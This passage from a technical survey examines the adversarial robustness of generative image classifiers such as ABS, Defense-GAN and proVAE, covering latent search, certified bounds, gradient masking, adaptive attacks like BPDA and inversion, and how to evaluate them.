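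The abstract of a December 2025 revision, retitled *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, still claims superior robustness to white-box attacks. The abstract of the 2025 journal version calls the attacks "diverse" and adds tests of other feature extractors on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither abstract mentions an attack adapted to the sampling, so the 80% and 50% are best read as upper bounds, and GBZ's history on the same kind of features suggests they could be very loose.

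## How much robustness does optimising the latent code give?

On MNIST, optimising the latent code gave the ABS classifier strong protection against perturbations of limited L2 length, but almost none against small changes to every pixel. ABS, by Schott and colleagues, takes the best of many random codes for each class and improves it with gradient steps. It kept 80% accuracy at an L2 limit of 1.5 and 8% at an L∞ limit of 0.3. ABS also has a guaranteed safe distance for each image, but the guarantee assumes that the search finds the best possible code, which searches of this kind often fail to do.

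### Why the optimiser can undo an encoder's error

An optimiser that starts from the encoder's code doesn't have to stay near it. For the score that ABS uses, the gradient with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z s_c = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,J_c(z)^\top\big(x - G_c(z)\big) - z$$

where J_c(z) records how each pixel of the decoded image responds to each latent coordinate. The first part moves the code so as to reduce the mismatch between the image and its reconstruction, and the −z pulls the code towards the origin. The encoder's weights don't appear anywhere. If an attack has moved the code of an upright 7 to that of a heavily slanted one, the reconstruction no longer matches the image, and the gradient pushes the code back towards upright.

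The perturbation is part of x, so it affects the gradient, but only through J_c. With eight latent coordinates, the decoder can change its output around a given code in only eight of 784 independent directions. A random perturbation of length 1.5 has a component of only about 0.15 in those directions. An attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in them, but they are the directions in which the decoder varies features of real digits, such as slant or stroke width, so the change is likely to be visible. This may be why the adversarial images for ABS often look like a mix of two digits. Schott and colleagues describe them as close to the boundary where a person would also hesitate.

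Optimisation has little room to improve accuracy on unaltered digits. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), a forerunner of ABS that compared reconstruction errors across classes, reports 97.81% accuracy on MNIST for a generative adversarial network (GAN) with an iterative search. A VAE that used its encoder's output instead of a search reached 98.35%. The two generators differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of search with encoding, but it suggests that a plain encoder is good enough when there is no attack.

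### Local minima, too few steps and unequal progress

Gradient ascent finds only a nearby local maximum. If a decoded 1 has its stroke ten pixels to the left of the stroke in the image, moving it one pixel to the right doesn't reduce the squared pixel distance, because the strokes still don't overlap. The gradient therefore doesn't point towards the much better code that would align them.

Studies of GANs report the same difficulty. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes single coordinates of the code that get stuck in local minima after an unlucky start, and proposes redrawing them at random during the descent. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) reports that finding the code for one MNIST image takes several minutes on average and may need several restarts. It also proves that the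 problem is NP-hard in general. For a four-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), no efficient algorithm can always decide whether some code produces a given output, unless P = NP.

That proof doesn't rule out a reliable way to search for the latent code in ABS. It concerns the worst possible network and lets the number of latent dimensions grow, whereas ABS has eight. Lei and colleagues also showed that solving one layer at a time recovers the code with high probability if the weights are random, each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, and the decoder can produce the image exactly. For images with added noise, their bound on the error in the code can grow by a constant factor at every layer. The recovery guarantee doesn't directly apply to ABS, because a trained decoder doesn't have random weights and an attacked digit is closer to the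 noisy case.

A small latent space probably helps gradient descent find a good latent code, but the size of the hidden layer also matters. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) tested gradient descent on random networks with 100 or 200 latent dimensions and hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Earlier work had concluded that large latent spaces make gradient descent fail. According to the 2020 paper, this is true only if the size of the hidden layer stays fixed. ABS expands eight numbers into 784 pixels, so by this standard it should be fairly easy to invert.

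But 50 steps is few compared with the 2020 experiments, where gradient descent could run for 10,000. ABS starts from the best of 8,000 random codes, so it has less distance to cover, but a typical code in eight dimensions is still about 1.1 from the nearest random one, or about 0.4 in each coordinate. Adam moves a coordinate by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 0.01, 50 steps cover about 0.5, which is just enough. For an unusual digit whose code is 4 from the origin, the nearest random code is about 1.7 away, or 0.6 per coordinate, and the search would stop short.

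Every class gets the same number of optimisation steps, so the search can converge for one class before it does for another. The inference gaps then differ between classes, and an attacker can look for perturbations that leave the true class's search unfinished.

An incomplete search can also protect a classifier by accident. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) used latent search to clean images before classification. They searched for the code whose decoded image was closest to the input, then gave that decoded image to an ordinary classifier. Because the problem is "highly non-convex", they ran a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starts. Because their method used no encoder, they expected it to be more robust than MagNet, an earlier defence that cleaned images with autoencoders.

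*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) considers both an ideal Defense-GAN, whose search for a latent code is perfect, and the real one. Against the ideal version, it constructs adversarial images that the generator itself can produce, so the search would return them unchanged and the ordinary classifier would mislabel them. The same images failed against the real Defense-GAN because its search often didn't find their codes. A better optimiser would have made Defense-GAN more vulnerable to that attack. This kind of robustness doesn't come from the generative model, and a longer search could remove it.

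### ABS on MNIST

Schott and colleagues compared ABS with an ordinary convolutional network, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. They also tested versions of ABS and the ordinary network that round each pixel to black or white. Each table cell after the clean accuracy gives the median adversarial distance and then the accuracy at the stated limit, both calculated over all attacks combined.

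| Classifier | Clean | L2, limit 1.5 | L∞, limit 0.3 | L0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
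| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS is clearly the most robust of the six under L2 attacks, as are the two versions of ABS under L0 attacks. Nearest neighbour, which needs no training, beat the adversarially trained network under L2, with 53% accuracy against 35%. Some of ABS's robustness therefore probably comes from comparing whole images by pixel distance, as nearest neighbour does. ABS's class models raise accuracy under L2 attack from nearest neighbour's 53% to 80%, and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 99.0%.

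The combined attacks lowered ABS's accuracy more than any single attack did. At the L2 limit, accuracy was 83% under the strongest individual attack and 80% under the combination. At the L∞ limit, the figures were 13% and 8%. Different attacks succeeded on different images, so another attack might well have lowered accuracy further.

### Why the limits give such different results

A simplified calculation explains most of the pattern for ABS. Fix one code for the true class and one for the closest rival. Let r be the distance from the clean image to the true class's reconstruction, d the distance to the rival's, and D the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two reconstructions (the rival's minus the true class's). If the codes have equal KL terms, the margin after a perturbation δ is

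$$\frac{d^2 - r^2 - 2\,\delta^\top D}{2\sigma^2}$$

The squared length of δ cancels because it adds the same amount to both reconstruction errors, so the attacker only has to make δᵀD larger than (d² − r²)/2.

Suppose r = 3 and d = 6, so the attacker needs δᵀD to exceed 13.5. Suppose also that the two reconstructions differ by 0.67 in each of 100 pixels and are identical elsewhere.

- Under L2, the best perturbation points along D, whose length is 6.7, so the attacker needs a length of about 2.0.
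- Under L∞, every one of the 100 pixels contributes 0.67 times the limit, so a limit of about 0.20 is enough.
- Under L0, a pixel contributes at most 0.67 however much it changes, so the attacker needs 21 pixels.

These invented figures are close to ABS's measured medians of 2.3, 0.23 and 22. The agreement is partly luck, because the figures don't account for the classifier searching for new codes for both classes after the perturbation. But they show how a classifier can be robust to a moderate L2 change and still fail under an L∞ limit of 0.3, which lets the attacker use every pixel where the two digits differ.

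Rounding removes most of this L∞ weakness without improving the class models. Nearly all pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, and the rounding threshold is 0.5. A change of 0.3 moves a black pixel to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, and a white one to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. Only pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold. Rounding alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy at the L∞ limit from 0% to 64%, so Binary ABS's 77% is due much more to rounding than to the latent search. Its median of 0.44 is also near the maximum for any classifier, since an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey.

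The same rounding makes L2 attacks easier. To turn a black pixel white, the attacker has to change it by 1 for ABS but only by just over 0.5 for Binary ABS, which adds about a quarter as much to the squared L2 distance. An L2 limit of 1.5 therefore allows two pixel flips against ABS and about nine against Binary ABS. This is consistent with the fall in L2 accuracy from 80% for ABS to 39% for Binary ABS. No single version of ABS achieves both the 80% and the 77%.

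Under L0, the adversarially trained network was less robust than the ordinary one, with a median of 4 pixels against 9. It had been trained only against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, whereas an L0 attacker can change a few pixels completely. Both versions of ABS limit the influence of any one pixel, as the calculation above illustrates. It is less clear why rounding raised the L0 median from 22 to 36, because an L0 attacker can set a pixel to pure black or white anyway. The L0 figures come from only two attacks: random black and white noise, and a greedy search that restores as many pixels as it can. Neither uses gradients, so these figures may overestimate robustness more than the others do.

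### The L2 guarantee

Besides running attacks, Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound on robustness. The bound is a radius ε within which no L2 perturbation can change the label, provided the search over latent codes always finds the optimum. It is calculated from the most a perturbation could lower the true class's score and the most it could raise a rival's.

Let z\* be the true class's best code for the clean image, and r the distance from the image to its reconstruction. After a perturbation of length at most ε, that code is still available, and its reconstruction is at most r + ε away. The true class's best score is therefore at least

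$$S^*_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) \;\ge\; -\frac{(r+\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|z^*\|^2}{2} + C$$

For the rival, let d be the smallest distance from the clean image to anything its decoder can produce. The perturbation can bring the image closer by at most ε, and the penalty on the rival's code can't be lower than zero, its value at the origin. So, as long as ε is smaller than d,

$$S^*_{\text{rival}}(x+\delta) \;\le\; -\frac{(d-\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} + C$$

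The constant C is the same in both lines, because all classes share the decoder's noise level σ and the fixed width of the code. It cancels when the two scores are compared. (In Binary ABS, the learned factor for each class prevents this, so the constants have to stay in the calculation.) The label is safe while the first bound is above the second, and setting the two equal gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d-r}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2\|z^*\|^2}{2(d+r)}$$

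If the two classes have equal KL terms, the second part disappears and the radius is (d − r)/2. For d = 6 and r = 3, it is 1.5. The true class is 3 units ahead, and each unit of perturbation can cut that lead by 2, because it can move the image one unit away from the true reconstruction and one unit closer to the rival's.

A typical code in eight dimensions has a squared length of about 8, so with σ = 1 the KL part reduces the radius from 1.5 to about 1.06. With nine rival classes, the guaranteed radius for an image is the smallest of the nine radii, or zero if any is negative.

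Averaged over the MNIST test set, the bound is 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. The ABS bound is smaller than the perturbation needed to turn one black pixel white. It is also far below the median of 2.3 that the attacks found, although a mean and a median aren't strictly comparable. Part of the difference comes from the derivation, which lets the perturbation point directly away from the true reconstruction and directly towards the rival's at the same time. One perturbation can do both only if the image lies on the straight line between the two. In the example with fixed codes, D had a length of 6.7 and the attacker needed a perturbation of 2.0. The guarantee allows for the worst case, in which D has a length of d + r = 9 and a perturbation of 1.5 is enough. Schott and colleagues note that a bound with a single perturbation for both classes might be tighter.

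The guarantee is much less useful under L∞. A limit of ε per pixel allows L2 lengths of up to 28ε, so an L2 radius of 0.690 covers L∞ changes of only about 0.025. The paper's appendix also derives a separate L∞ bound, but the expression printed for the true class can't be right, because it has the perturbation raising that class's score. In the worst case, the score falls by

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(2\varepsilon|a_i| + \varepsilon^2\big)$$

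where a_i is the reconstruction error at pixel i. At ε = 0.3 and σ = 1, the ε² terms alone add up to about 35. The true class's lead in the example is only 13.5.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Nearest neighbour has the same guarantee. If the closest training image with the right label is at distance r and the closest with a wrong label is at distance d, no perturbation shorter than (d − r)/2 can change the label. Nearest neighbour can find both distances exactly by checking all 60,000 training images, but ABS has to search a continuous space.

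Any code for the true class gives a valid bound on r, so an imperfect search only makes the stated radius smaller than necessary. An imperfect search for d makes the radius too large. If the closest rival image the search finds is at distance 6 but another code gives 5, the real radius is 1.0 instead of 1.5. A valid certificate would need proof that no rival code gives an image closer than d, and gradient descent can't provide that proof.

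The guarantee also assumes that the search on the perturbed image finds a code at least as good as the clean image's, although ABS starts again from random points. Suppose the new search ends with a true-class score that is lower than the score at the old code by g. With equal KL terms, the radius shrinks to

$$\frac{d-r}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2 g}{d+r}$$

In the example with σ = 1, a shortfall of 4.5 reduces the radius from 1.5 to 1.0, and a shortfall of 13.5 reduces it to zero. The 0.690 therefore applies to ideal inference and isn't a certificate for the program that Schott and colleagues ran.

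They reply that the latent space is smooth and small, and that brute-force random sampling makes gradient descent unlikely to start in the wrong region. This is plausible for ordinary digits. But smoothness doesn't rule out several peaks, and squared pixel distance creates them for images with thin strokes, such as MNIST digits.

One way to get a guarantee for the actual program would be to drop the gradient steps. If ABS drew its 8,000 codes per class once and reused them for every image, it would be a nearest-neighbour classifier over 80,000 decoded images, with a known penalty for each. The search would then be exact on clean and perturbed images, and both assumptions would hold. However, the reconstructions would be coarser, which would increase r and probably reduce both accuracy and the radius.

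### Certifying the encoder instead

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, kept the encoder and computed, for each image, a provable lower bound on the ELBO under any perturbation within an L∞ limit. They call the resulting model proVAE.

The method is interval bound propagation, which starts with an interval for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its largest value is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 and its smallest is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The intervals pass through the encoder, the random draw of the code and the decoder, and give upper limits on the reconstruction error and the KL term, which together give the lower bound on the ELBO. Training maximises this bound instead of the ELBO.

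The table shows average values on unperturbed test images and the values guaranteed within the limit used in training.

| L∞ limit in training | MNIST, ELBO | MNIST, guaranteed | CIFAR-10, ELBO | CIFAR-10, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard VAE) | −28.4 | none | −76.1 | none |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 | −44.4 | −105.2 | −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

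The training also helped against real attacks. On ten MNIST digits, PGD with a limit of 0.1 lowered the standard VAE's ELBO from −28.3 to −114.0, while the ELBO of the model trained for that limit fell only from −41.3 to −50.1. Even the model trained for a limit of 0.01 did much better than the standard one, with its ELBO falling from −31.1 to −59.1. However, the training makes the VAE a worse model of clean images. Its samples are less sharp on MNIST and become blurs on CIFAR-10.

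Robust training may not have to make the generator worse. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that training a VAE on adversarial perturbations improved its image quality and its robustness. The paper tested the model against attacks on text-guided image editing and against poisoned training data, but it offers no certificate, and its tests don't involve class scores.

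Unlike the ABS guarantee, Condessa and Kolter's covers the computation that actually runs, apart from the sampling error in estimating the ELBO. But it certifies only a likelihood, and a generative classifier needs its label certified. Their single VAE models all ten digits, so it gives no class scores to compare. With a separate VAE for each class, the method would guarantee a minimum score for the true class, but an attacker could still raise the score of another class. Condessa and Kolter call this an into-distribution attack, which makes an image from outside a model's distribution look as if it belonged. They leave this problem to future work because they consider it substantially harder.

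The two approaches could partly complement each other. If a classifier started from a certified encoder's output and accepted only changes that raised the ELBO, the true class's score could never fall below the certified value, even with a poor optimiser. This guarantee would replace the ABS assumption that the search on the perturbed image finds a good code. The rival classes' scores would still need a proven upper bound. Interval arithmetic can provide one, but the paper's formula for the smallest possible square of a quantity would need correcting first. It takes the smaller of the squares at the two ends of the interval, which gives 1 for an interval from −1 to 2, although the smallest square is 0. The resulting bounds might also be too loose to separate the classes. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.1, the guaranteed ELBO is already 158 below the clean one, and the true class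 would have to lead its rivals by more than that on the clean image.

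## Did the attacks fail because the classifier was robust or because they could not follow its inference?

Defense-GAN, which cleans an image by latent search before an ordinary network labels it, withstood early attacks mostly because the attacks had no useful gradient to follow. The answer for ABS is more mixed, because a later attack fooled a two-class version with perturbations 21% to 27% smaller than those needed by the attack its designers had built for it, but much of its robustness remained.

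### Why a search hides the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defence's design can cause gradient masking:

- The gradient is missing or wrong, for example because the classifier rounds its input.
- The gradient is random, because the classifier draws random numbers.
- The gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through a long computation.

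Latent-variable classifiers can mask their gradients in three ways. Binary ABS rounds pixels, the deep Bayes classifiers draw random codes, and ABS and Defense-GAN run an optimiser. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

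To see what a search does to the gradient, let z\* be the code that minimises the search's loss ℓ(z; x), and let h be the score that the attacker wants to change. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dh}{dx} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial z^*}\,\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x}$$

Ordinary backpropagation gives every factor except ∂z\*/∂x, which is how much the code z\* changes when a pixel changes. This factor has no formula because a numerical search produces z\*.

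In Defense-GAN, the image affects the label only through z\*, so the whole gradient passes through the search. An attacker who treats z\* as a constant gets a gradient of exactly zero. The same is true of the Gaussian mixture VAE of Ghosh and colleagues, which also searches for a code and chooses the label from its position.

ABS is different because its class score is the same function that the search maximises. At a maximum, a tiny movement of the code leaves the score unchanged, so ∂h/∂z\* is zero and the difficult term disappears. Economists call this the envelope theorem. The gradient of a class score is then (G_c(z\*) − x)/σ². If D is again the rival's reconstruction minus the true class's, the attacker lowers the margin fastest by moving the image along D. This takes one ordinary search per class and no differentiation through the optimiser, even though Schott and colleagues caution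 that the structure of ABS "prevents the computation of gradients", which might give it an unfair advantage.

The shortcut gives the gradient of the margin at the codes the search has just found, but does not account for whether the next search will find them again. It can therefore expose model failures, but it would miss an inference failure in which a perturbation traps Adam at a poor code for the true class.

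### Ways to estimate the gradient

Yang and colleagues attacked their own defence with BPDA, an approximation that treats the cleaning step as the identity function when computing gradients. Other simple functions can also replace a difficult component, but they should replace it only in the backward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using the replacement in both the forward and backward passes made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

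Small errors in a BPDA gradient often average out over many attack steps, but a long search can make the approximation poor. Croce and colleagues addressed this problem when they attacked a defence by Shi and colleagues, which adjusts an image over several gradient steps. They averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images instead of using only the last. Accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with 51.0% in the original evaluation, which used only a transferred one-step attack. BPDA can also be unnecessary. Yoon and colleagues used it on a defence that removes noise with a generative model, and reported 69.7% accuracy. All the defence's steps were differentiable, and an attack with the real gradients reduced accuracy to 33.7%.

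The second of those attacks also averaged over 200 random runs. This technique is called expectation over transformation, or EOT, and it relies on the gradient of an average being the average of the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x,r_k)\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial s(x,r_k)}{\partial x}$$

Here s(x, r_k) is the classifier's score for the image x on run k, with random draws r_k. The attack on GBZ averaged over 100 codes in this way. Averaging can also help when the classifier isn't random but its score changes abruptly between similar images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested a network whose activation function is designed to break gradients, and averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially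 trained version. The ABS score may also change abruptly, because a tiny change to the image can alter which random code is the best starting point.

Finite differences let the attacker estimate the gradient without differentiating the classifier. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, runs the classifier again and divides the change in score by the change in the pixel. For an MNIST image, each gradient estimate takes at least 784 extra searches, and their random starting points make it noisy. In the earlier example, where the two reconstructions differ by 0.67 in a pixel and σ = 1, changing that pixel by 0.01 changes the margin by only 0.0067. If the margin varies by 0.1 between runs, the noise is about 15 times larger than the change being measured. A bigger pixel change reduces this problem but estimates the local slope less accurately, so Schott and colleagues tried several sizes.

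Implicit differentiation uses the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at the best code. If a pixel changes, the code has to move just enough to keep it zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial z\,\partial x}$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to z. Take an image with a single pixel x, a decoder G(z) = 2z and the loss (2z − x)² + z². The slope in z is 10z − 4x, so the best code is 0.4x. The formula agrees: H is 10, the mixed derivative is −4, and −(1/10)(−4) = 0.4. For ABS, H would be only 8 × 8 and easy to invert, although computing second derivatives through the decoder still takes work. The formula also assumes that the search has converged, which 50 steps don't guarantee.

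Unrolling treats every step of the search as a layer of one very deep network and backpropagates through all of them. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.05, each step computes

$$z_{t+1} = 0.5\,z_t + 0.2\,x$$

The derivative of the code with respect to x is 0.2 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.35 after three, approaching the correct value of 0.4. With real decoders, the loss can curve downwards in places, and there each step magnifies the derivative. Growth of 5% per step multiplies it by about 17,000 over 200 steps. Unrolling also uses a lot of memory.

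### The inversion attack

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, avoid most of the long computation by differentiating through only its last part. For each update to the image, their inversion attack works as follows:

1. Run the search normally, for example with Adam, to find z\*.
2. Take five gradient steps uphill, away from z\*.
3. Go back down from there to z\*, and backpropagate through this short path only.
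4. Use the resulting gradient to move the image towards a misclassification while keeping the perturbation small.

The attack uses the largest step size that, in a trial run, still lets the descent return to z\*. It adjusts the balance between misclassification and perturbation size by binary search. It starts once from the clean image and once from an adversarial image that the generator can produce, and keeps the smaller successful perturbation.

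In the one-pixel example, five steps give a derivative of 0.3875, or 97% of the correct value. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the search has found the optimum and that the steps are small enough and stay close to it. The approximation is worse if the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. With the same learning rate and a curvature of 0.2 instead of 10, five steps recover only about 5% of the correct value. Like the ABS shortcut, the attack follows small movements of z\*, so its gradient does not account for the possibility that a search from new random points might end somewhere else.

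To make the attack faster, they trained an encoder that supplies a good starting code for each search. The attack then needed about half as much computation as BPDA against Defense-GAN, and a hundredth as much as a finite-difference attack that uses 50 random directions per update.

They tested the attack on two-class problems: threes against fives from MNIST, and planes against horses from CIFAR-10. They trained their own networks and plotted accuracy against perturbation size for 100 images. The table gives the average L2 perturbation needed on MNIST. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so halving the distances makes them comparable with those on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

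| Latent dimensions | Defense-GAN, BPDA | Defense-GAN, inversion attack | ABS, earlier attack | ABS, inversion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 | 6.16 | 4.85 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 | 5.65 | 4.14 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 | 5.34 | 3.90 |

On CIFAR-10, the inversion attack also left both defences with lower accuracy than the other attacks at the same perturbation size.

### Defense-GAN

Cutting the latent space of Defense-GAN from 32 dimensions to 8 makes it appear 63% more robust under BPDA, but only 3% more robust under the inversion attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to BPDA's identity approximation, which requires the attacked image to be close to its reconstruction. A generator with few latent dimensions reconstructs images poorly, so BPDA's gradients are wrong and the defence looks stronger than it is. The earlier BPDA attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* used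 a generator with 128 dimensions, which suits the approximation better.

The original results already showed signs of masking. Samangouei and colleagues listed the difficulty of backpropagating through the search among their method's advantages. Under a one-step white-box gradient attack, one of their classifiers kept 94.7% accuracy on MNIST with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200, and they concluded that more steps made it more robust. But black-box attacks on the same classifier, also with 200 steps, reduced accuracy to between 91% and 93%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 48% to 59% under black-box attacks and 88% under the white-box attack. An attacker with full access can also run the black-box attacks, so accuracy should not have been higher under the white-box attack.

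For another of their classifiers, lengthening the search from 400 steps to 1,600 raised clean accuracy on MNIST from 98.7% to 99.6% but lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 90.8% under black-box attack, which doesn't need the search's gradient. They suggest that a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise.

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a white-box attack with no limit on the perturbation should fool any classifier every time, but the unrolled attack on Defense-GAN succeeded at most 30% of the time. This is another sign that the attack was at fault. The paper's own BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 55% with perturbations of L2 length up to about 4 on the usual pixel scale. For an ideal Defense-GAN with a perfect search, adversarial images needed perturbations only 1.46 times as large as for the unprotected network. The generative model therefore seems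 to provide some real protection, but much less than the first experiments suggested.

### ABS and the Latent Descent attack

Schott and colleagues designed an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent:

1. Use the encoders to find the most likely wrong class for the current image.
2. Move the image 1% of the way towards that class's reconstruction.
3. Repeat both steps until ABS gives a wrong label.
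4. Use binary search to reduce the perturbation as far as possible.

At an L2 limit of 1.5, Latent Descent left ABS with 85% accuracy. The Boundary Attack, which sees only labels, left it with 83%. DeepFool, a gradient attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, also left it with 83% when using finite-difference gradients. On Binary ABS, accuracy was 97% under Latent Descent and 41% under DeepFool. Rounding probably explains most of Latent Descent's failure on Binary ABS, because small changes to a pixel have no effect until its value crosses the threshold.

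Even without rounding, Latent Descent moves the image in a slightly wrong direction, because it heads straight towards the rival's reconstruction while the margin falls fastest along D. Part of the perturbation therefore goes into changes that help both classes equally, such as making the image as blurry as a VAE's output. In the earlier example, where the image was at a distance of 3 from the true reconstruction and 6 from the rival's, a perturbation of 2.0 along D was enough, compared with 2.25 straight towards the rival's reconstruction.

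Chen and colleagues call their baseline for ABS "BPDA", but it adapts Latent Descent. The inversion attack improved on it by 21% to 27%. This improvement is weaker evidence about gradient masking than the Defense-GAN result, because the derivative through the search should contribute almost nothing to an ABS score once the search has converged. The improvement may come from a better direction, the second starting image or searches that hadn't converged. An attack that freezes the codes and moves along D would help separate these explanations.

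Reducing ABS's latent space from 32 dimensions to 8 made it more robust under both attacks, increasing the necessary perturbation by 15% under the older one and 24% under the newer one. This consistency makes it more likely that the effect comes from the class models. Chen and colleagues link the effect to "holes" in the latent space, which are codes that produce images unlike the class's own. They also conclude that ABS is still about as robust as an adversarially trained network, although it was clearly more robust than one in the original L2 tests.

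It is uncertain how far these results apply to the original ABS. The two-class version has only one competing class, and its search ran for up to 350 steps instead of 50. Its average distance with eight dimensions, 2.4 on the usual pixel scale, is close to the median of 2.3 that Schott and colleagues measured, but the tasks are too different for this to confirm the older figure. Running the inversion attack on the released ten-class model would be a more direct test.

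### What a convincing evaluation needs

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, treats correct gradients as a precondition for any valid evaluation. A latent-variable classifier needs a separate attack for each stage, because each stage hides the gradient differently. The evaluator can attack the encoder by backpropagating through it, while checking for the vanishing gradients that GRILL was designed to restore, and can attack the sampling by averaging over many draws. Freezing the codes is enough to attack the optimiser in an ABS score, but a defence like Defense-GAN requires the inversion attack or implicit differentiation. The evaluator should then run every resulting image through the complete classifier and count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

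A standard suite such as AutoAttack can't replace this work. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as two versions of PGD, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB and the Square Attack. Only the Square Attack works without gradients, and the other three would get none from a Defense-GAN whose code treats z\* as a constant.

The attacker's and the classifier's optimisers both have to converge. More attack steps shouldn't lower accuracy further, and a very large perturbation limit should bring it to zero. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also identifies unequal computing budgets as a problem, and offers a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks under identical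 conditions. For a latent search, it would also help to compare the estimated gradient with finite differences on a few images, holding the random starting points fixed.

If the classifier is randomised, the evaluator should classify each image repeatedly and report how many attempts the attacker gets. For two randomised defences, *Obfuscated Gradients* counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. That rule excludes most chance errors, which an evaluator can report separately.

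Attacks without gradients are especially important here because they work from the search's actual results, including any failure to find a good code. Croce and colleagues used one that relied only on predicted labels against a defence that raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. The attack reduced accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as for the undefended classifier. Random noise is a much weaker test. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

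Simple attacks remain useful alongside adaptive ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns hostile instructions hidden in a language model's input, non-adaptive attacks were stronger than adaptive ones in 8 of 24 cases. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) proposes another check, which uses worst-case probes introduced during training, and reports weaknesses that standard evaluations had missed.

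An attack should treat the rival classes as carefully as the true class. It should target all nine, because the closest rival on the clean image may not be the easiest to reach. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a corrected loss reduced the accuracy of one ensemble of networks on CIFAR-10 to just under 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels, with five random starts per label and a check after every step, reduced it to below 5%. An attack on ABS also needs a thorough latent search for each rival. If the search misses a rival's best code, the attack may move the image in a poor direction and make the classifier look more robust than it is.

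## Does the classifier still fail when inference is exact or nearly so?

Small perturbations still cause errors in a classifier built on a normalising flow, which computes every class score exactly. A poor search therefore can't explain these errors. On MNIST, one standard attack changed the predicted label of every digit within an L2 limit of 1.5. ABS kept 80% accuracy at the same limit, although its search was only approximate.

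### A classifier with no inference gap

A normalising flow is a network that runs in both directions. It turns an image x into a code z with as many numbers as the image has, and running it backwards turns the code into exactly the same image. Only one code could have produced each image, so there is no integral to approximate. The change-of-variables formula gives the likelihood:

$$\log p(x|y) = \log p(z|y) + \log|\det J(x)|$$

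Here J(x) describes how each number in the code changes with each pixel, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches volume near x. For example, if an image has a single pixel and the network computes z = 2x, with a standard normal density for the code, the network stretches the pixel axis by a factor of 2, so the density at x is twice the normal density at 2x. Without that factor, the total probability of all images would be a half instead of 1.

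Computing a general determinant would take far too long for a colour image with 3,072 values. Flows avoid this with layers that leave half of their input unchanged and use it to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. To undo a layer, the network subtracts the shifts and divides by the scales. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

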